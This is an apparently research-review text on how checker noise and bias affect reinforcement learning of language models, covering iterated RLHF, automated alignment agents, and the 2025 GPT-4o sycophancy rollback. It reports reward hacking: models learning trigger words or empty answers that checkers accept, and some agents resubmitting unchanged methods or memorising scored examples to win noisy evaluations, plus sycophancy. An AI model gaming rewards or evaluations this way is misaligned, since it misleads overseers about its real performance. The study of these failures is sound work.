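Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether checker errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. In their simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · J/√(q(1 − q)) · p²(1 − p)²,

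where η is the learning rate. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Learning also stops when p is 0 or 1, so the algorithm can't teach a model to solve a problem that it never solves by chance.

On this account, training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training on correct marks but reaches the same result. The formula describes only the average path. Dividing by the standard deviation gives noisy marks the same spread as clean ones, but they contain less signal. The developer therefore needs about 1/J² times as many answers to estimate the direction of an update equally well, or four times as many at J = 0.5.

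Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the marks of individual answers and trained five times in each setting. The table shows average accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
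|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change is in the predicted direction, and the gains are roughly proportional to J, as one would expect if noise slows learning and training stops early. The experiment therefore can't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as training with clean rewards, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

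The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the formula implies for such a small value. Rad and colleagues say this may be because a failing model writes answers that exceed the length limit and automatically score zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. The formula partly explains this. When a model is usually wrong and the checker accepts no wrong answers, the few accepted answers get large advantages. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a signal 2.3 times as strong with false negatives as with false positives. With groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.25, because most groups contain no accepted answer when the errors are false negatives. For a model that is nearly always right, the formula gives a stronger signal with false positives instead, so the result may not hold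 late in training.

### Flipping questions, groups and single answers

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for every answer to some questions, so that right answers counted as wrong and wrong ones as right. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Although J was only 0.2, this was 95% of the gain the model made without flips. With half the questions flipped, J is zero, and the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

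The starting score of 4.8% seems too low to reflect Qwen2.5-7B's underlying ability, since Cai and colleagues measured 52.0% for the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. If the model mainly had to learn how to present its answers, a weak signal may have been enough to produce most of the gain. Gupta and Joshi report one score per setting and no spread between training runs, so the 3.9-point loss could be partly due to chance.

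Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, directly compared flips of different sizes. They used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and rewarded each answer by the share of tests it passed. At a noise rate of 10%, they flipped either every result in a group, one test's result across the whole group, every result for a single answer, or individual test results. The table gives the best score on 90 held-out problems, with the number of training runs in brackets.

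| What was flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 (4) | 90.5 (3) |
| Whole groups | 89.1 (6) | 90.0 (3) |
| One test for the whole group | 89.3 (2) | 89.1 (1) |
| Single answers | 86.4 (2) | 86.6 (1) |
| Single test results | 85.4 (2) | 87.5 (1) |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flips of single answers or results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most rows are based on one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

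The average mark of a right or wrong answer is the same in all four cases, so J alone cannot explain the difference. When a flip affects the whole group, every advantage changes sign, so with a 10% flip rate the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one. If every answer in a group is right, a flip marks them all wrong, but the group has no effect on the weights in either case.

Flipping the checker's verdict on single answers can break up such a unanimous group. With eight right answers and a 10% flip rate, there is a 57% chance that the checker rejects at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, about twice the size of the +1.29 in the earlier example. The algorithm then adjusts a model that was already answering correctly, as Rule 2 adjusts a funnel that was already on target.

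Real checker errors probably fall between these extremes. A wrong reference answer affects the grading of every answer to a question, while an unusual format may affect only one. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same question, though part of this may reflect question difficulty. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong throughout training.

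Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with higher rates of whole-group flips, using three to six runs per setting. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the loss in score was below 1 point at rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. In single runs, the best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

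These experiments mainly measured average loss. Whether noise also makes training less predictable depends on the spread between runs, and there is little evidence on that. In Plesner and colleagues' final scores, the standard deviation between runs for Qwen3 8B was 1.9 points with 10% whole-group flips and 1.3 without flips. For GLM4 9B, it was 1.2 points with flips and 0.6 without. The spread was larger with flips for both models, as expected, but with three to six runs the differences could easily be due to chance. Rad and colleagues plotted confidence bands for their five runs per setting but drew conclusions only from the averages.

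### Why the results conflict

Other researchers found much larger losses for some models. According to Gupta and Joshi, when El Mansouri and colleagues flipped marks independently, different models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi argue that most such disagreements come from differences in the kind of noise and the training setup.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping. When they restored it in a short test, the noisy run's score rose by about 6 points. Clipping limits how far one batch of rewards can move the model, so a batch with many false rewards does less harm. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has little effect on the average training path when updates are small. Their result doesn't rule out a benefit when updates are large.

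The same experiment used a KL penalty, which changes where training ends. The penalty adds a term to Rad and colleagues' formula that pulls p back towards its original value. The model settles where this pull balances the pull of the reward. The reward's pull is proportional to J, so a lower J leaves the model closer to its untrained state, and more training does not change this. Without a penalty, the average path leads to the clean result for any positive J, although a constant step size would still leave a noise floor.

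The training budget affects how much noise reduces the gain, even without a penalty. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a model trained at J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the clean run's gain after two passes through the data. Qwen2.5-7B achieved 95% of its clean run's gain at J = 0.2, probably because training continued until the clean run had little left to gain. A developer who stops after a fixed number of updates will therefore see a smaller gain even if the noise only slows learning.

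None of this fully explains why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at J = 0.4. The model may have rarely found correct answers, so that random updates outweighed a weak signal. There is little evidence on models of this kind, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A model cannot learn to exploit random reward errors. But if a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, GRPO makes that word more likely, because it reinforces whatever earns a high reward. This error is bias rather than noise, so averaging over more answers only makes the model learn to use the word more reliably. Pass-or-fail rewards prevent heavy-tailed errors, but they do not prevent this bias.

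J can be high at the start of training despite this danger. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger and the checker always accepts them, while it rejects 10% of right answers at random. J is then 0.89. But a wrong answer with the trigger always scores 1, while a right answer averages 0.9, so training favours the trigger. As more wrong answers contain it, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J falls towards −0.1.

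In a controlled study summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with checkers that accepted some wrong answers. A model trained with correct marks reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that was rewarded only half the time did not cause this damage, because correct answers earned more. In general, the damage grew with the trigger's reward advantage over other answers and with how often the model produced it before training. With a trusted check at every tenth step, runs that would have stalled were only delayed, but preventing collapse required a trusted check at every second step.

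Language models used as checkers have triggers that nobody planted. One judge could be fooled by phrases that sound like the start of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted, so the average of the ten runs would not describe any of them well. Whether a run fails this way depends partly on whether the model happens to find the trigger, so an exploitable bias can make training very unpredictable.

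Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. In one study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. A checker that wrongly rejects a kind of answer may teach the model to avoid such answers. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Gains from random rewards

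At J = 0 the marks carry no information, so training should not help. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gain from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain at most 0.002 before clipping stops further increases. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because its probability can rise by at most 11%. Random rewards raise and lower both tokens' probabilities equally often, but for the common token clipping stops only the decreases. Updates without any signal could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in the style of computer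 code, which helps it solve mathematics problems.

Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues instead point to the model's strength as the explanation. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to be the cause, and they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

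Contamination is also consistent with the gains largely vanishing on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and with Llama and OLMo2 models improving little or getting worse. But it doesn't by itself explain why random updates would bring out memorised answers, so contamination and clipping may both contribute. The studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, and the dispute remains unresolved.

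The dispute matters for the flipping experiments because a model that improves under random rewards would seem to tolerate almost any noise. A run at J = 0 tests for this. Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing at 50% flips (J = 0), so its gain at 40% depended on the remaining fifth of the signal. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points at J = 0. Plesner and colleagues' model could still learn something at 50% because they left the penalty for badly formatted answers intact.

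### Correcting the gradient

A developer who knows the checker's error rates may be able to compensate for them. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, both of which assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The backward correction replaces each mark r with (r − a)/J. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. Dividing by J also magnifies the noise, so the method becomes unstable when J is small or when the developer overestimates the error rates.

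The forward correction needs only b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The weight averages zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

Both corrections multiply the marks by a constant or add a constant to them, and GRPO's third step, group normalisation, undoes these operations. Cai and colleagues therefore skipped that step and used the corrected values directly.

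The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the errors came from a real rule-based checker.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based marks | Second opinions, no correction | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
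| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. When Cai and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight answers was right, the advantage disappeared for two of the four models.

Correcting for the noise produced larger gains when the noise was artificial and depended on the format of the answer. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Training on these marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both formats. With the forward correction, the average rose to 31.9%. Noisy rewards also cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the training, from 73.9% to 43.9%, and the correction prevented this loss. Both declines are evidence against the idea that noise only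 slows learning.

Why the correction works is less clear. If errors are as random as Cai and colleagues assume, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average and is only J times as long, so a higher learning rate would lengthen it equally well. Skipping the normalisation changes more, because the forward correction then also learns from groups in which every answer has the same mark. In the experiments with artificial random errors, none of the five variants skipped the normalisation without also correcting the marks, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

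Cai and colleagues averaged scores over five random seeds but do not make clear whether these were five training runs or five rounds of testing. The untrained models' scores have a spread of 0.2 to 0.9 points, which can come only from testing. The trained models' scores have a similar spread, so it may not include variation between training runs. If it doesn't, a gain of 2 points could be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

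El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a reward model's error rates from a labelled sample and applied a similar correction, which improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points. But Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model's own mistakes. Such errors depend on the question, and the method assumes that they don't. Only rechecking the labels helped. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against errors that the model can learn to trigger.

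## Repeated rounds of feedback and retraining: controlled experiments

In the experiments with noisy checkers, the checker stayed the same while the model learned. Developers who train on human feedback often retrain the reward model too. In each round, they collect people's preferences between pairs of the current model's answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and train the language model to score higher on it. The next round compares answers from the newly trained model, so an error in one round can shrink or grow in later ones.

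### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds in which a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than human labellers, decided which answer was better. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that learned from the gold model's preferences had 70 or 160 million. Each round used preferences on 1,000 instructions and took 6,000 training steps. Since the gold model could score any answer, the researchers could see when training raised the learned reward but not the gold score, which they call overoptimisation. The errors they studied come from the small reward models, since they do not describe adding random errors to the labels.

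They varied three choices about what carries over between rounds:

- **Preference data:** the latest round's only, a sample of constant size from all rounds, or everything.
- **Reward:** the latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores, or one reward model with averaged weights.
- **Starting point:** the base model from before the first round, the model from the end of the last round, or a blend of the models from the start and end of the last round.

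In the first round, training the model beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the base model drove its gold score below zero. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the base model kept positive scores even at that divergence, whichever preference data the researchers used, though keeping all the data worked best. The learned reward moved closer to the gold score with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

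Keeping all the data helped partly because the fourth reward model had four times as many labels. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did better than in the first round, with no more labels. Fresh labels therefore help by themselves, probably because they cover answers that the previous reward model overrated. Combining several reward models added little when they had 70 million parameters, but with the larger ones, using the mean or minimum score worked almost as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round.

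The starting point determined whether a model could recover from a bad round. Models that continued from the end of the last round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, so training had fewer distinct answers to select from. Restarting from the base model removes any exploits learned in the last round, but it also discards useful changes, so each round can improve the base model only as far as one round of training allows. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

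Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for every setup but one, which had four. They plot the spread over seeds but give no numbers for it, so the paper doesn't show numerically whether later rounds became more predictable. More seeds would have taken a lot of computing time, since each needed about 35 hours of training on one GPU and another 18 hours of scoring.

The model that each round starts from could affect how predictable the results are. Suppose each round of training adds an independent random error with variance τ², and later rounds do not correct it. After four rounds, the error variance is τ² if every round restarts from the base model and 4τ² if every round continues from the last, as under Rule 4 of the funnel experiment. If half of each round's change carries over, the variance is 1.75τ². Real reward errors can do more damage because training selects the ones that raise the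 reward.

### How a model's answers steer the next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about retraining. They argue that the usual method ignores part of the gradient. Let θ be the language model's weights and φ the reward model's. After retraining, φ depends on θ, because θ determines which answers people compare. The average reward J therefore depends on θ in two ways, and its gradient has two terms:

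dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ/dθ).

Standard training uses only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. The second term measures how a change in the model's answers would alter the next reward model and therefore the reward. Without that term, the model shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those ratings, but by then the model has shifted to other answers on which the reward model has had little training, and the cycle repeats. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

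Their correction puts back an approximation of the missing term. Suppose the reward model rates an answer at r when its true value is U. One small training step on that answer changes its rating in proportion to

−(r − U)‖∇r‖²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the rating with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction adds a multiple of this quantity to the reward. For example, let ‖∇r‖² be 2 and the multiple 0.2. An answer rated 8 but worth 5 then gets a corrected score of 6.8, while one rated 7 but worth 9 gets 7.8, so training now favours the better answer.

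Developers don't know U for new answers, so a second version of the correction estimates the error from how the ratings changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If an answer's rating has just fallen, the old rating was probably too high, and the new one may be too.

Both versions simplify the theory by counting only an answer's effect on its own rating, whereas the exact term counts its effect on the ratings of all answers. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best solution. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they examined in a small neural network, although simplifying the calculation usually changed the direction of the correction very little. U is whatever the labellers reward, so if they overrate a kind of answer, the correction will favour it too.

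### The test on Llama-3.2-1B

Gauthier and colleagues tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. At each of 500 steps, the model generated eight answers to a prompt and was then trained to imitate one of them. Standard training used the answer with the highest reward, while the two corrected versions used the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of Llama acted as the labeller, favouring answers it was more likely to generate itself.

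The researchers then had another language model compare the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The version of the correction that used the labeller's preferences won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. The version that estimated the error won 242 and lost 201, a win rate of 54.6%.

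The first comparison gives the correction an advantage, because the correction consulted the labeller when choosing answers and standard training did not. The second comparison is fairer, but its results are much closer. The reported p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, so neither p-value accounts for variation between seeds. All the reported comparisons are between trained models, so they cannot show whether standard training made Llama less truthful than it was at the start.

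The evidence for collapse itself is clearer in a simulation that Gauthier and colleagues ran with five seeds. A simulated policy searched a ten-dimensional space for the point with the highest true value. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the last 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Widening the layers to 256 units removed most of the collapse. Standard training also came close to the best point when the small network was trained on every past sample, but using the last 500 did not reliably help.

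### A bias tied to quality

A model can't exploit random reward errors. In both studies so far, training exploited errors that the labels could reveal. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examined a bias that accurate labels instead reinforce. The paper uses "tampering" to mean a model's influence on its own preference data, not over-adjustment, which is Deming's sense of the word.

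Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the other half were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected answer did.

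When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model learned to favour the word along with quality, because preference labels record which answer is better and not why. In similar pairs, the reward model gave the answer with "AI" the higher reward 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%.

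The effect disappeared when Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word "AI" and quality. It persisted when outside reward models that gave lower scores to the word chose the best of up to 16 answers, because the answers with "AI" were still better. The researchers built the link deliberately, and it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter.

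They also tried repeated rounds, keeping all the preference data and restarting from the initial model, much as in Wolf and colleagues' most successful setup. Rounds two and three amplified the bias about as much as the first. It grew more slowly in round four, and round five largely suppressed it, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues attribute the change to the new data. Once nearly every answer mentions AI, both answers in a new pair usually do, so preferring one over the other no longer favours the word. If this held for every new pair, the share of all pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned AI would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by round five. In a separate test, a share of 5% was enough to amplify the bias in selection among several answers, so dilution may not fully explain the change.

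### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Starting point of each round | Data kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Base model | All | Less exploitation each round, with shrinking gains |
| Wolf and colleagues | Last round's model | Sample from all rounds | No recovery |
| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Last round's model | Last 50 samples | Collapse |
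| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Last round's model | All | Close to the best point |
| Hahm and colleagues | Initial model | All | Bias amplified, then suppressed in round five at a cost in quality |

The first two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Wolf and colleagues also found that models failed to recover when training continued from an exploited model, and Gauthier and colleagues also got good results when they kept all the data. Restarting removes the exploit from the model, while keeping old data prevents the reward model from losing earlier corrections. Either may be enough to break the cycle, but none of these experiments varied both while holding other conditions equal.

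Gauthier and colleagues emphasise that a small reward model may be unable to represent what people value. Model size matters in both studies, but it cannot fully explain the collapse in the simulation, because the same small network did well when given all the data. Forgetting is at least as plausible a cause of the collapse.

The pace of retraining also differed. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model four times, with 6,000 steps of language-model training between labelling rounds. In the simulation, the reward model received five new samples after every 15 policy updates, 4,000 times in all, so it always learned from a narrow set of recent answers.

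Hahm and colleagues' result has a different cause. The biased answers in their data really are better, so accurate labels keep rewarding them. Retraining can correct an error only if the new labels penalise it, as they do in the first two studies once training has exploited the error.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of proposing a change, training a model and testing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this task to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results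 and continued until progress stopped or 48 hours had passed.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these figures. A method that closed 50%, 40% and 10% of three gaps scored 27%. If a method closed none of the gap on one benchmark, its whole score was zero. This discourages agents from improving one benchmark at the expense of another, but it also means that noise in one benchmark can reduce a method's score to zero.

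The researchers used several protections against tuning to the test:

- The agents never saw test questions, and a program checked their code for benchmark data before each run.
- Each agent described its method in writing before seeing the result, so it could not change its explanation afterwards.
- One more benchmark for each problem remained completely hidden from the agents.
- The researchers also examined the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over several turns and looks for bad behaviour.

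On all ten problems, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri is the cleaner test of the methods they chose. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every Petri comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is a partial retest because luck in those training runs could not have influenced the agents' search. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

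The size of the gains is less certain. Chen and colleagues note that selection makes the best of about 150 scores too high on average. They also compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, whose ideas did worse. But they trained each human idea with three seeds, and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The researchers classified 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its problem, but none became a reported method.

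The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged general ability, but only if the 95% interval for the score after training lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends 6.4 points either way, so a method could pass despite losing nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the limit at 11 to 13 points and say the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller decline. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five problems. Testing the difference between two such scores directly would detect losses of about 9 or 10 points and would probably have flagged most of those five.

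In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had optimised this same Petri score, so the result lacks the independent check of the main experiment. Such checks cover only known problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on harder questions could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving developers wrongly confident in the result.

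### Do gains from agents that edit training code last?

Other agents edit the training program itself. *ConflictGuide* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which an agent changes the code, trains a model, and keeps the change if a single score improves or restores the previous version if it doesn't. This loop can produce the inflated records described earlier unless the agent retests the version it is trying to beat.

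Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, found that the share of helpful changes in public logs of such agents fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round onwards. The agents may have used up the easy improvements, but an inflated record would also produce this decline, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Results on held-out tests are mixed. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), twelve runs started from an empty program for analysing recordings of Quran recitation, and all produced working programs that scored much higher than the empty one on held-out data. Across its runs, one kind of agent consistently kept its methods general even when this lowered its score, while another consistently memorised the examples that determined its score. In *RSIGym* (2026), the more heavily trained of two candidates scored lower in eight of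 ten comparisons and higher by one task in each of the other two. If the extra training made no difference, the more heavily trained candidate would score lower in at least eight of ten comparisons about 5% of the time.

None of these results shows how many of the changes an agent keeps would still help after training again with new random seeds. Testing on held-out questions detects memorisation but not a lucky training run, so researchers would have to retrain both the original and the edited program several times to find out.

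### Gain and dead bands

None of these experiments varied the gain or used a dead band, so they do not directly test the best gain or adjustment limit from control theory. The closest thing to a gain is the blend in Wolf and colleagues' study, which carries over a chosen fraction of the last round's change. They report no comparison of different fractions. The fraction also differs from G because it limits what the next round inherits, not how strongly the current round responds to the reward.

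Chen and colleagues' check on general ability ignores small losses, as a dead band does. But the size of the loss it tolerates depends on the number of test questions rather than the cost of retraining, so in that respect it is more like the limits on a control chart. The basic code-editing loop has no such tolerance and keeps any measured improvement.

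## Adjustments and changes in released models: observations

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments that researchers designed. Developers of released models make similar adjustments but usually publish only the result. OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one that went wrong, an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT then ran on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the 12 months before the episode, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model before launch.

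The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April.

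OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers, who chat with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mainly the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

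OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring a saved model avoided the adjustment error of a new training run, but it also lost any improvements from the update.

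### Noise, bias or a missing test

Noise is an unlikely explanation for the mistake, although neither report gives the sample sizes or margins of error needed to rule it out. If noise were the cause, repeating the tests would probably have given OpenAI a different answer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A trial with one in 10,000 of them, each stating one preference, would measure the share who preferred the new model with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Noise may have exaggerated the benefits of the small changes that OpenAI combined, which would make the update less useful than expected but wouldn't by itself push the model towards flattery.

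Bias explains the direction of the change better than noise does. Users sometimes reward agreement, and collecting more ratings does not remove that preference. The A/B test had the same weakness because OpenAI used it to judge the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI was therefore checking the update with much the same signal it had added to training, and a larger trial could have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. This reading rests on OpenAI's own judgment, which it called an early assessment. It published no comparison of models trained with and without the new signal.

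The missing test is the best-documented part of the explanation, since OpenAI states plainly that no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. The record also points to biased feedback, which probably made the model more sycophantic. Giving the thumbs ratings less weight would have made that shift smaller but no easier to detect.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. The testers' doubts were justified this time, but neither report says how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how many good updates the new rule might block.

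### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 had changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

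Chance differences between runs cannot explain changes this large. Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice each. About 3% of the March version's answers and 7% of the June version's changed between runs, while 27% changed between the two versions.

The meaning of the scores is less clear. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that the model had switched from one guess to the other without losing any ability.

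The later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version of GPT-4 classified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites correctly, while the June version got 2% of the primes and nearly 100% of the composites right. These figures fit the essay's account of June better than its account of March. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of composites in the tested range have one, and many of those are easy to recognise. The March version probably could spot easy composites and guessed on hard ones. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and its average reply length fell from 638 characters to 4.

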